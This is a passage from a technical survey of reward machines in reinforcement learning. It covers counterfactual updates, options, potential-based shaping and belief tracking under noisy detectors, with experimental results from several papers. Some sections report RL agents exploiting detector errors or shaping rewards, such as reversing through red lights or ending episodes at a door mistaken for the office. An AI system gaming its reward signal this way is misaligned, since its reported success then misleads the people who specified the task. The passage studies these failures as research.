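The algorithm can also report how good its policy is. Yang and colleagues cite a method by Ashok and colleagues that works within a time budget and returns a policy with a bound on its error. In a hard environment the bound may be 1, in which case the user at least knows that the policy comes with no guarantee.

All these guarantees apply only to finite environments whose states the agent can observe, so they don't cover neural networks in continuous environments. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* also calls the existing methods with optimality guarantees highly sample-inefficient. Alur and colleagues observe that existing algorithms have nevertheless worked well in continuous environments, and suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning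 possible.

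## Learning with the machine in view

So far the machine has served mainly to make the reward Markov, which requires giving the algorithm only the current machine state as an extra input. But the machine also specifies the reward that the same step would have produced in every other machine state, and an algorithm with access to the machine can learn from that too. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that a reward machine is a way of representing a reward, and that adding intermediate rewards is only one of at least three uses for its structure. Toro Icarte and colleagues developed methods that reuse each experience in every machine state, split the task into subtasks, or shape the reward.

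### Ordinary learning on the product

Their baseline is Q-learning on the product MDP. After taking action a in (s, u), receiving the reward r and reaching (s′, u′), the agent makes the update:

Q(s, u, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, u′, a′)

The arrow means that the entry on the left moves a fraction α of the way towards the value on the right. If the episode ends, that value is just r.

The drawback is that the agent has to learn from scratch in each machine state. A robot that has walked to the office a thousand times without coffee has learned nothing about how to get there with coffee, because the two situations have separate entries in the table.

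### An update for every machine state

Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) remove this duplication. After each real step from s to s′, software goes through all the machine states ū. For each one, it looks up the state ū′ to which the machine would have moved and the reward r̄ that it would have given, then makes the update:

Q(s, ū, a) ← r̄ + γ · max Q(s′, ū′, a′)

The earlier example on three squares shows the effect. The agent went from the hallway to the office without coffee, came back, fetched the coffee and delivered it. Suppose that every entry starts at 0, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. After that one episode, the relevant entries are:

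| Situation and action | Ordinary Q-learning | CRM |
|---|---|---|
| carrying coffee, in the hallway, go east to the office | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| carrying coffee, at the coffee station, go east | 0 | 0.225 |
| no coffee yet, in the hallway, go west to the coffee station | 0 | 0 |

Under CRM, the agent has already learned from its first trip to the office, made without coffee, that the same move earns 1 with coffee. If it fetches the coffee at the start of the second episode, the last entry rises to about 0.10. With ordinary Q-learning, the entry doesn't reach that value until the third episode.

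Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that CRM with a Q-table converges to an optimal policy under the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning. The machine state doesn't affect how the environment responds to an action, so the real step from s to s′ is a fair sample for every machine state. Some of the extra updates are wasted, such as those for leaving the office with coffee, because the episode would have ended at the office. These updates do no harm when Q-values are stored in a table.

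The extra updates are not always fair samples. In the box-collecting task of Levina and colleagues, a box disappears once the robot picks it up. If the robot later crosses the empty square, CRM would create an experience in which a robot that still needs the box crosses its square and finds nothing. Levina and colleagues therefore restrict the updates to machine states the robot can still reach. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) handles automata whose state affects the environment by sharing experience only between automaton states with the same transition probabilities.

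When a reward machine has clocks, varying the time on each clock as well could create too many extra experiences. *About Time* (2025) limits the number by using only clock values close to the real one, typically within five units.

CRM developed out of Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which Toro Icarte and colleagues published with the first reward machines in 2018. QRM keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state. When Q-values are stored in a table, the two methods make identical updates. With neural networks, QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input.

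### One option for each edge

Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) splits a task into options, one for each pair of connected machine states. An option is a policy that runs until a stopping condition holds. The agent learns these options, and a higher-level controller chooses which one to run next. The machine for fetching both coffee and mail has nine options, of which five move the machine to a new state and four keep it in the same state. In their experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues left out the options that keep the machine in the same state and those that lead to a broken decoration.

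An option for moving the machine from u to v receives the machine's ordinary reward, plus a bonus r⁺ on the step that moves the machine to v, or a penalty r⁻ if the machine moves somewhere else. Each real step updates all the options at once, much as in CRM. When an option ends after k steps, having collected a discounted reward of R, the controller makes its own update:

Q(s, u, v) ← R + γᵏ · max Q(s′, u′, v′)

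Here s is the state where the option started, and s′ is the state where it ended. The controller makes far fewer decisions than the agent takes steps, so the value of a reward propagates quickly back to the start of the task.

The drawback is that options are short-sighted. Suppose one coffee station is 3 steps from the agent and 12 from the office, while another is 5 steps from the agent and 4 from the office. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 1, the coffee option is worth 0.81 if it goes to the nearer station and 0.66 if it goes to the other, so it learns to use the nearer one. The delivery then takes 15 steps instead of 9, and its return is 0.23 instead of 0.43. More training does not help, even with tabular learning. The controller cannot correct the mistake either, because it has only one option that leads from "no coffee" to "carrying coffee". A designer could give each station its own machine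 state, but would have to know in advance that the choice of station matters.

Levina and colleagues instead change the reward for finishing a subtask. The agent gets the full reward if the timing of both the subtask and the whole episode matches the best episodes so far, and less if it rushed the subtask or the episode ran longer. They prove that this correction preserves the optimum in the tabular setting. When they removed it in tests with neural networks, the agents settled on worse policies. For instance, a simulated running robot learned to reach its leftmost target at full speed, although it then had to turn round.

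### Shaping from the machine's own values

The last method gives the agent some reward before it completes the task. Reward shaping of this kind assigns a potential Φ to every state and adds to each reward the term:

γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials from the machine alone. They treat it as an environment in which the agent can make any propositions true, and calculate the value v(u) of each machine state u. This works for simple reward machines, whose rewards do not depend on the environment's state or the action. In the coffee task with γ = 0.9, the terminal states have value 0. The state "carrying coffee" has value 1, because the next step could be a delivery, and "no coffee yet" has value 0.9 · 1 = 0.9. The potential is −v(u), so it is −0.9 before the agent has coffee, −1 while it carries coffee and 0 at the end.

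| What happens | Task reward | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|
| the agent moves about without coffee | 0 | 0.9 · (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 |
| it gets the coffee | 0 | 0.9 · (−1) + 0.9 = 0 |
| it moves about with coffee | 0 | 0.9 · (−1) + 1 = 0.1 |
| it delivers the coffee | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| it breaks a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |
| it breaks a decoration with coffee | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

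Waiting earns slightly more with coffee than without, which provides the intended encouragement. But breaking a decoration, which the designer wanted to forbid, now earns an immediate reward of 0.9 or 1.

This does not change the best policy, because the shaping terms add up to the same amount on every path. Each potential enters the discounted sum twice with opposite signs, and over an episode of T steps only the ends remain:

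γᵀ · Φ(last state) − Φ(first state) = 0 + 0.9 = 0.9

An agent that breaks a decoration immediately collects 0.9. One that waits two steps before breaking one collects 0.09 + 0.081 + 0.729 = 0.9. One that waits forever collects 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. An agent that gets the coffee on its first step and delivers it on its third collects 0 + 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.9, plus 0.81 for the delivery. Every policy gains exactly 0.9, so their ranking stays the same.

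The calculation needs a potential of 0 at the end of every episode, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) also states. A designer therefore cannot give broken decorations a worse potential than deliveries. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the condition also covers time limits. If a limit stops the robot after ten steps while it is carrying coffee, and the software leaves the potential at −1, the shaping terms add up to only 0.55, and the robot would do better by breaking a decoration.

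### How harmless shaping misleads a learner

While a learner's estimates are poor, they don't reflect the fact that the terms cancel. Suppose every Q-value starts at 0 and the agent tries each action once with α = 0.5. The estimate rises to 0.45 for breaking a decoration and 0.045 for waiting, but stays at 0 for getting coffee. The agent now favors breaking decorations, and will do so until it has explored enough to learn that fetching and delivering the coffee is worth more than 0.9 in total.

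Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains the effect more generally by proving that shaping a Q-table has exactly the same effect on behaviour as leaving the rewards alone and adding Φ(s) to the initial Q-values. This holds for the usual rules for choosing actions, which depend only on differences between Q-values. In the coffee task, initial values of 0 become −0.9 and −1, which are below anything the agent can earn, so whatever it tries first looks better than everything it has not tried. Wiewiora warns that pessimistic initial values can make the time to find a goal grow exponentially with the size of the problem, whereas optimistic ones keep it polynomial in deterministic environments.

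In their grid experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues started every Q-value at 2. In the coffee task, shaping is equivalent to starting them at 1.1 and 1.0 instead, which is still optimistic but much closer to the true values. That may be why shaping helped there. With initial values of 0, potentials of the opposite sign, 0.9 and 1, would probably work better. The penalty would then be 0.09 or 0.1 for each step of waiting and 0.9 or 1 for breaking a decoration.

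Müller and Kudenko tested how much Q-learning's initial values matter. On a 25 × 25 grid, they used the true optimal values as potentials, the best guidance such potentials can offer. Q-learning quickly learned the way to the goal when its initial values were 0, but did not learn it within 100,000 steps when they were 1 or −1.

They add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state to make up for unsuitable initial values. The constant also changes the reward for ending an episode, and in one grid task some runs got stuck repeating a route that the time limit had once cut off. With DQN, the right constant depended on the task. In a cart-pole task the agent almost never succeeded with any positive shift of the rewards, while in a task of driving a car uphill a shift of 1 worked best.

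### What survives the move to neural networks

| Method | With a table | With a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning on the product | converges to an optimal policy | no guarantee |
| CRM | converges to an optimal policy | no guarantee |
| Options | can settle on a worse policy | can settle on a worse policy |
| Shaping | leaves the optimum and convergence intact | leaves the optimum intact, but training may not find it |

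The losses in the right-hand column come from the network rather than the machine. Extra CRM updates are merely wasteful in a table, but they use up part of a network's capacity. CRM also trains the network on situations that the agent's own policy did not produce, which is one of the three ingredients of the instability described at the start. CRM therefore needs an algorithm that can learn from another policy's experience, such as DQN. PPO, a popular method, learns only from its current policy's behaviour, so it cannot use the extra experiences directly.

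With a neural network, shaping is also no longer exactly equivalent to setting initial values. A programmer can set every entry of a table to 2, but an untrained network outputs a different number for each state, and these numbers change before the agent has visited those states. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the methods help deep learning.

### The experiments of 2022

Toro Icarte and colleagues published the main comparison in 2022. The baseline also received the machine state throughout, so the differences measure the benefit of using the machine's structure rather than of having a memory.

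The researchers first tested the methods with Q-tables in two grid environments. In the office grid, the agent rotated through four tasks: deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol four locations, always without breaking a decoration. Over 60 runs, CRM quickly learned to do all four optimally and far outperformed the baseline. The options-based method learned even faster at first but settled on worse policies. Reward shaping improved the baseline and CRM but made the options-based method worse, and the researchers could not determine why. When the agent had to learn only the hardest task, delivering both coffee and mail, CRM's lead over the baseline shrank.

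The Minecraft-like grid has ten tasks, from making a plank to the five-stage task of getting a gem. On ten random maps with six runs each, the methods ranked in the same order, but the gaps between them were much larger. The gaps grew because the agent rarely finds a reward by chance on this grid, where the researchers call Q-learning alone hopeless.

The water world is a box of coloured balls that bounce off the walls. The agent steers a white ball and has to touch others in a given order, for example red, then green, then blue, without touching any other colour. Positions and speeds are continuous, so the agents used double DQN, a variant of DQN that is less prone to overestimating values. CRM again found the best policies, both when learning ten tasks together and when learning only the red-green-blue task. In the ten-task experiment, shaping made every method worse. QRM performed about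 as well as CRM with much smaller networks, of 64 units per layer instead of 1,024, but it needed a separate network for each machine state.

The last environment was HalfCheetah, the six-jointed robot from the earlier example that runs laps between two points. Its actions are continuous, so the agents used DDPG, which trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. After training, the robot completed about 9 laps in 1,000 steps with CRM and about 6 with options, averaged over 20 runs. With options, it ran at full speed until it reached each point and overshot, while with CRM it learned to brake in time. DDPG on the plain product was still no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days.

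The ranking reversed in a second HalfCheetah task, in which the robot had to run past four markers and reach a fifth, F, with a reward of 1,000 only at F. The options reached F in fewer than 90 steps, while CRM took 120 steps in some runs and was unreliable. The options receive a bonus at every marker, and running to each one at full speed is close to the best policy overall. CRM adds little here because no machine state earns the reward until the robot has reached F. In the lap task, by contrast, a robot that reaches one end of the course by accident gets a useful experience for the machine state in which that end is the target.

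The comparison counts steps in the environment, and by that measure CRM and the options look cheaper than they are. The average running times were:

| Experiment | Product | CRM | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
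| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

With several tasks, the software creates experiences for every machine state of every task, which explains the long times in the middle rows. The extra computation matters little for a physical robot, because each step is slow and wears out the robot, but it can cancel much of the advantage in a fast simulator.

### Newer learners and harder tasks

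Tests from 2025 and 2026 confirm the general pattern and show where CRM stops working. Levina and colleagues gave each method a million steps on tasks whose parts the agent can complete in any order. The options learned fastest with two boxes to collect but failed with eight. CRM learned good policies, but its running time grew exponentially along with the number of machine states. Beyond five boxes, the ordinary machines no longer fit in memory.

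They also trained HalfCheetah to visit several positions in any order, using TD3, a successor of DDPG. CRM succeeded with three positions, but only their own method, which includes the reward correction described above, succeeded with four.

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) reports worse results for CRM. It trained a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot on five navigation tasks each, with 5 million steps per run. CRM with shaping succeeded in 61 per cent of test episodes when the point mass had to visit two goals in either order, but in at most 4 per cent for the other 14 combinations of agent and task. A method that learns a separate option for each goal succeeded in 76 to 100 per cent of episodes without obstacles, but in at most 15 per cent with them. The paper's own method succeeded in 60 to 100 per cent of episodes in all 15 combinations.

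The shaping may explain part of CRM's failure. It had not helped in continuous environments in 2022 either, and Manganaris and colleagues did not test CRM without it. But their other results suggest that the main problem is finding any reward at all. Their method gives the network the coordinates of the current goal and uses hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as if the place the agent reached had been its goal. Without hindsight replay, the method's average success rate fell from 91.5 to 12.9 per cent, even though it still had the automaton.

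CRM changes the machine state in a stored experience, and hindsight replay changes the goal. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) combine the two in *Do It for HER*. Hindsight replay cannot use a bare proposition such as "at the shelf", so they write propositions as formulas over the raw state, such as "the robot's distance from the point (x₀, y₀) is less than r". Hindsight replay can then move the point to wherever the robot ended up. In continuous control tasks with complex goals, the combination did better than CRM alone.

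A reward machine can still enable a deep learner to solve grid tasks that it would otherwise fail. In *ARM-FM* (2025), DQN with a reward machine earned nearly the maximum reward on three difficult exploration tasks. Plain DQN, DQN with a curiosity bonus and an agent built on a language model made no progress on any of them.

Results for shaping are mixed. *RECREG* (2026), which concerns safety rules that an automaton can monitor, tested potentials based on the shortest path through the automaton. With these, one of its learning algorithms became slightly unstable and settled on a worse policy. A potential based on the automaton's cycles made learning more stable and led to the optimum. Both kinds of shaping leave the best policy unchanged, so they differ only in how they guide an agent that has not yet found it.

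### Memory and exploration

A reward machine records what the reward depends on, which may be less than the agent needs to know. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) uses a grid with an invisible path. A wrong step sends the agent back to the start, but the path stays the same throughout the episode, so the agent has to find it by trial and error and remember it. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. A machine with a single non-terminal state describes that reward perfectly but contains no information about the path, so reading its state doesn't help the agent.

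The agent's network has to supply the memory instead. Malegaonkar and colleagues compared five kinds of network with memory and one without, each trained for 20 million steps. With the plain reward, the networks with memory reached the goal in only 14 to 20 per cent of test episodes. A bonus for seeing something new raised the two best networks to 56 and 63 per cent. It barely helped two older designs, which reached 17 and 18 per cent, and it reduced the success of the network without memory, which cannot remember what it finds while exploring, from 6 per cent to zero.

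They then added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path, which by their analysis does not change the best policy. Every network's success rate fell to zero. The agents learned to stay on squares they knew to be safe until time ran out. Either of two exploration bonuses restored the better networks' success rates to between 55 and 59 per cent, though one bonus was only about a third as large as the penalty. In a second environment, where the agent could not wait anywhere without a penalty, a similar penalty did not cause a collapse.

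Frequent rewards alone did not solve the problem. When the agent earned 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, the two best networks reached 67 and 75 per cent without any bonus. When it earned small rewards equally often for re-entering squares it already knew, no network exceeded 7 per cent. Designers who add intermediate rewards to a machine should therefore attach them to events that require the agent to learn what the task needs.

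## When the propositions are detected wrongly

The learning methods in the previous section all need the correct machine state at every step. Software computes that state from the labels, so the labels must be correct too. In a grid world, the labelling function can be a few lines of code that compare the agent's position with a list of squares. For a robot with a camera or an agent that reads text, it is usually a trained model, which will sometimes be wrong. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that loses reward for running a red light. Slush on the lens, glare from the sun or a truck in front can hide the colour of the light.

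The theorems about automata and rewards start from the labels. They concern the probability that the sequence of labels satisfies the formula, and the corresponding statement about the world is weaker:

P(the world satisfies the formula) ≥ P(the labels satisfy it) − P(at least one label is wrong)

### How small errors add up

Suppose the detector for "coffee" has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, so that on each step without coffee it fires by mistake with probability 0.01. A single false alarm moves the reward machine for coffee delivery from u₀ to u₁, and there is no transition back. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n steps is:

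1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false positive, the probability of at least one false alarm is 10 per cent after 10 steps, 63 per cent after 100 and 99 per cent after 500. After a false alarm, the robot goes to the office empty-handed, and the labels record a completed delivery. If the labels satisfy the formula with probability 0.95, this guarantees only a probability of 0.95 − 0.63 = 0.32 that a run with 100 such steps actually satisfies it. To keep the risk of a false alarm below 5 per cent over 100 steps, the false-positive rate must be below about 0.05 per cent.

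Missed detections matter less here. A robot whose detector misses the coffee can stay at the station for another step, and the probability of two independent misses in a row is 1 in 10,000. Missed detections matter more for a prohibition, because a violation is never recorded if the detector misses the decoration. A false alarm only ends an episode that was going well.

Rare events make false alarms harder to live with. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, work through an office of 108 squares, two of which have coffee. Their sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, both where there is coffee and where there is none. By Bayes' rule, the probability that there really is coffee when the sensor fires is:

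(0.99 · 2/108) / (0.99 · 2/108 + 0.01 · 106/108) ≈ 0.65

About a third of the alarms are false because squares where a false alarm can happen outnumber squares with coffee 53 to 1.

Real errors are often not independent. A camera that mistakes a certain lamp for a coffee machine will probably do so every time. If the lamp stands on one square in a hundred, the detector's average error rate is still 1 per cent, but a robot that never passes the lamp makes no errors and one that passes it on every run makes an error on every run. (The stochastic reward machines of Corazza and colleagues do not help with any of this, since they allow for noise in the rewards and take the labels as exact.)

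### The machine state as a hidden variable

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, treat the problem as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the environment is still Markov but the agent's observations may leave out part of the state. Here the full state is the usual pair of environment state and machine state, and the agent never sees the machine state. It can instead keep a belief, a probability for each machine state given everything it has observed so far. Li and colleagues assume that the agent receives the true reward during training, for instance because someone has instrumented the training environment, but has to act on the detector's output alone.

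The choice of detector provably does not affect which behaviour is optimal. The detector's output is a function of observations the agent already has, so an ideal learner could do without it. A good detector helps only by making learning easier.

Hiding the true labels is also harmless in principle if the agent sees the whole environment state, because it could then work out the labels itself. Otherwise, hiding them can reduce the reward the agent earns. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides at the start which of two actions will earn 1 on every step. An agent that reads the true label "heads" can collect the full reward from then on, while an agent without the label has to guess and averages half.

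### Three ways to compute the belief

The simplest method is thresholding. If the detector gives a proposition a probability of at least 0.5, the software treats it as true and runs the machine as usual. This produces a single machine state with no record of how uncertain it is, and one wrong step affects all later ones.

Independent updating keeps the probabilities. If b(u) is the current belief in machine state u, and the detector assigns probability P(L) to each set of propositions L, the new belief is:

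b′(u′) = Σ b(u) · P(L)

The sum runs over every combination of u and L that takes the machine to u′. This calculation treats every step as independent evidence. Li and colleagues give the example of a mining robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot cannot tell gold from iron pyrite, and it gives a certain square a 0.3 probability of containing gold. After one dig there, its belief that it has gold is correctly 0.3. After two digs on the same square the belief is 0.51, and after k digs it is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which passes 0.97 at the tenth. The correct value is still 0.3, since either every dig on that square yields gold or none does.

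Independent updating also cannot use new evidence to reverse an earlier update. Suppose the coffee robot has a belief of 0.5 that it picked up a coffee, then looks into its cup and finds it empty. The belief should fall to 0. But the machine has no transition from "carrying coffee" to "no coffee yet", so no label can move probability in that direction, and the belief stays at 0.5 or above.

The third method predicts the machine state directly from the history, usually with a recurrent network trained on recorded episodes and their true machine states. Li and colleagues prove that, of the three, only this one can always produce the correct belief in a POMDP, given an ideal model. However, it needs a lot of training data. They used 2,000 labelled episodes per environment, or between 103,000 and 3.7 million steps. The network also works for only one machine, so a new task needs a new network,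 whereas a detector for "gold" can serve any task that mentions gold. If a transition of the machine is very rare, there may never be enough examples to learn it.

### Gold, red lights and unwashed dishes

The 2022 paper tested the first two methods on the mining task with an adjustable amount of error. Each move reduced the reward by 0.05, so digging everywhere was a poor strategy. Thresholding did well while all errors were small and failed as soon as one of them crossed 0.5. Independent updating did poorly overall. A corrected version that counted each square only once did much better, but it needs a table of squares and is hard to apply to images.

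The 2024 paper compared all three methods in four environments, with eight runs each. In Traffic Light, a car must fetch a package from beyond an intersection and return. It has only a forward-facing camera, so it cannot see the light when it reverses. In Kitchen, a robot must make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the robot can check this only from inside the kitchen. In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car reads the name of one of 18 colours, touches the pillar of that colour and drives to a portal.

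| Environment | Thresholding | Independent updating | Prediction from history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | digs up pyrite nearby and goes to the depot | digs repeatedly on the same squares | digs on several squares, then goes to the depot |
| Traffic Light | reverses through the intersection, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | goes in and does the chores | wanders about outside | goes in and does the chores |
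| Colour Matching | solves the task | solves the task | solves the task |

Prediction from history worked nearly as well as having the true labels in all four environments, though in Mining the researchers wrote the correction for repeated digs by hand instead of training a network. An agent with memory but no machine made little progress in any of the environments, so a machine can help even when the agent tracks its state poorly.

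The Kitchen result follows from the same arithmetic as the repeated digging. After ten steps outside, independent updating puts the probability that a given chore is done at 1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98, and the probability that all three are done at about 0.95. The true probability that all three are done is 1/27, or about 0.04. Thresholding succeeded in Kitchen partly by luck. The probability that a given chore was done was 1/3, which is below 0.5, so thresholding treated every chore as undone. This was often false, but it sent the robot into the kitchen.

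Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, to label pictures from Traffic Light without task-specific training. With thresholding or independent updating, GPT-4o tracked the machine state nearly as well as their custom detector. The test used recorded episodes from a random policy, so it did not show what an agent would learn to do with GPT-4o as its detector. The pictures were also simple, and the only question was about the colour of a grid cell.

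### Errors that the policy seeks out

The reversing car is an example of a systematic error, one that occurs in a particular place or situation. A learning agent can learn to reach that situation, whereas random false alarms spoil some runs whatever the policy does. A detector's error rate on random recordings is therefore a poor estimate of its error rate after the agent has trained.

Li and colleagues (2022) conclude that simple methods tend to "exploit errors in their own model". "Exploit" is a little strong, because the reward in these experiments came from the true labels, and the car did lose reward for running red lights. But the penalty arrived only when the car got home. Until then, the predicted machine state was the same whether the car had waited or reversed through the red light, which probably made it hard for the learning algorithm to trace the penalty back to the crossing.

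An agent trained on the true reward can also learn to avoid situations where the detector is unreliable. In Colour Matching, the detectors were least certain near the distance at which a pillar counts as touched, and the trained agents could avoid the problem by driving closer. Thresholding and independent updating both tracked the reward machine's state poorly on random trajectories, but agents trained with either method solved the task.

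An agent has more incentive to exploit detection errors when the reward itself comes from the detector. Parac and colleagues train their agents with such a reward. At each step it equals the rise in the belief that the task is complete, minus the rise in the belief that it has failed, and an episode ends once the two beliefs sum to at least 0.5. They compute the belief by independent updating and acknowledge that this can inflate it. In their example, two extra steps on the same square raise the belief that the robot has coffee from 0.65 to 0.96 without any new information.

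Such a reward can reinforce a mistake. Suppose the robot has its coffee and passes a door that looks a little like the office, so the detector gives "office" a probability of 0.3 on every step there. Two steps at the door raise the belief in a completed delivery to 0.51, which earns about 0.51 and ends the episode. At the real office, the detector gives a probability of 0.8, so a delivery earns 0.8. With γ = 0.99, the door is the better choice if the office is more than about 45 steps further away, and more training would only strengthen the agent's preference for it.

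Parac and colleagues report that the inflation had minimal impact in their experiments. The documented failures with reward machines come from small simulated environments, including two that Li and colleagues built to challenge existing methods. These failures show that a policy can converge to exploiting a detector's errors, but not how often this would happen with an ordinary detector in an environment not designed to provoke it.

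### Learning and acting with noisy labels

Parac and colleagues' method also learns the reward machine, which is harder because a false label can look like a rule of the task. For each noisy episode, it samples ten label sequences that might have been the true one. A logic-based program then searches for a small machine that fits most of the sample, and may ignore unlikely sequences if fitting them would complicate the machine. The agent trains with this machine until the machine predicts too poorly how episodes end, and then the program searches again.

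The tests covered three tasks in the office grid and three in the water world. Each task had noise on the sensor for the first event it requires, except the coffee and mail task, which had noise on both of those sensors. The method solved all six tasks at a sensor confidence of 100 or 90 per cent. At 80 per cent it had trouble only with visiting four places in order, where one set of maps brought the average down. In most cases, it performed about as well as an agent with a correct handwritten machine, though it took longer to train. An earlier method that treats every label as correct did well on most tasks without noise but much worse with it.

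A confidence of 80 per cent means that 80 per cent of the alarms are genuine. Because coffee is on only two of the 108 squares, a sensor has to be right on about 99.5 per cent of steps to achieve this. The sensor in the earlier calculation, with its 1 per cent error rate, has a confidence of 65 per cent, which is below the lowest level in these tests.

Two further tests were less favourable. At 80 per cent confidence, agents could learn to visit three places in order, but did worse with four and failed badly with five. If each detection has an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, all of them are right 51 per cent of the time for three places and 33 per cent for five, so the program gets fewer clean examples as places are added. The researchers also replaced the artificial sensors with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes, which recognised coffee much better than the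 office or the decorations. With these classifiers, neither the learned machine nor the handwritten one led to the best performance, so the problem was mostly the labels.

In the coffee task with noise on every sensor, the learned machine did better than the handwritten one. Under the handwritten machine, a little of the belief shifted from "no coffee yet" to "delivered" on each step, which could end the episode too early. The belief shifted more slowly under the learned machine. A correct specification is therefore not always the best one to run on noisy sensors, although a machine that differs from it is harder to justify to whoever wrote the specification.

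In the same experiment, the results of thresholding depended heavily on the threshold chosen. At 80 per cent confidence, a threshold of 0.7 accepted every alarm and worked well, while a threshold of 0.9 rejected every alarm and the program could not learn a machine. The method also assumes that the agent always knows whether an episode has ended in success or failure. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could provide this information, but the supervisor would then be a second detector that has to be perfect.

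### Using what is physically possible

Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, label images with a vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about pictures. They correct its answers in two ways. They measure how often the model is right and wrong about each proposition on a small set of labelled recordings, and they supply a prior, P(L | u), for which labels are possible in each machine state. The updated belief is proportional to:

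Σ b(u) · P(L | u) · P(detected labels | L)

As before, the sum runs over the combinations of u and L that lead to the new machine state. If the machine state records that a drawer is still locked, for example, the prior for "open" is 0 because a locked drawer cannot be open. A false detection of "open" then has no effect, however confident the model is.

The method of tracking mattered a great deal for a simulated robot arm, but it hardly mattered on a grid or in a simple 3D world because the labels there were so reliable. The table gives average success rates over five runs.

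| Task | Labels taken as correct | Independent updating | Error rates and prior | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both and lock them | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Independent updating was no better than ignoring the noise, which agrees with the warnings of Li and colleagues. The corrected belief matched the true labels on three of the tasks, but not on the only task that requires recognising a closed drawer and a closed window. The model recognised these least reliably, and no method of handling the labels made up for its errors. When Parac and Ardon flipped 2 per cent of the labels at random in two grid tasks, success fell to 0.79 and 0.85 with the corrected belief, and to 0.55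 and 0.70 when the agent took the labels as correct.

These agents also trained on rewards that came from the detector, but this was a weak test of whether training leads a policy to seek out the detector's errors. The robot-arm agents learned from a fixed set of recordings, so they could not search for views that the detector mislabeled. The agents that learned by trial and error trained only on the grid, where the labels were almost perfect. The correction also treats errors on successive steps as independent, so if the detector mislabels the same drawer in every frame, the belief can still become badly wrong.

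### Learning the detector from the rewards

A neural reward machine replaces the hand-built detector with a network and learns it from the rewards. In the original design of 2024, Umili and colleagues supplied the machine and trained only the detector. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, train both together. From the raw observation, a network computes a probability pⱼ for each symbol j. A matrix Tⱼ holds the machine's transition probabilities for that symbol, and another matrix, R, turns the machine state into a prediction of the reward:

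q′ = Σ pⱼ · (q · Tⱼ)

predicted reward = q′ · R

Here q is the belief over machine states before the step and q′ is the belief after it. The first line is independent updating in matrix form. Because every part is differentiable, training can adjust the network and both matrices until the predicted rewards match the ones the agent received. A temperature setting pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, so the learned machine behaves more like an ordinary one.

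Dewidar and Umili tested this on navigation tasks in which the agent has to visit some items, sometimes in a given order, and in half the tasks also avoid others. The agent saw either its coordinates or a 64 × 64 pixel image. Over five runs per task, it generally earned more reward than an agent with a recurrent network, especially in the tasks with something to avoid, perhaps because violations bring an immediate penalty to learn from. Allowing 30 machine states instead of 5 made little difference, but the designers had to supply the correct number of symbols, which was five.

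This removes the need for labelled images but loses part of the purpose of a specification. The agent infers the machine from the rewards, so someone still has to supply correct rewards. The symbols also have no fixed meaning. Swapping two of them in both the network and the matrices leaves every prediction unchanged, so anyone reading the learned machine must first find out what each symbol responds to. The symbolic reward machines described earlier also need a trained detector when the input comes from a camera.

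### When conditions change

None of these experiments changed the lighting, the camera or the building between training and testing. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, Li and colleagues kept training their detectors on the agent's own experience, to show that partial observability is hard even without such changes. Parac and Ardon measured their model's error rates on recordings from the same environments where they tested the agents.

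The agent's belief is accurate only if the error rates used to compute it are accurate. In the office of 108 squares, a coffee sensor with 90 per cent confidence has a false-positive rate of about 0.2 per cent. If evening light raises this rate to 2 per cent, the probability of a false alarm within 100 steps rises from 19 to 87 per cent, and only about 48 per cent of the alarms are genuine, but the agent still treats each one as 90 per cent certain. It cannot detect the change because it has no true labels to compare with its belief. Somebody has to label new recordings, which should come from the trained policy because it may spend most of its time where the detector is least accurate.

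## Where the specification comes from: people, language models and data

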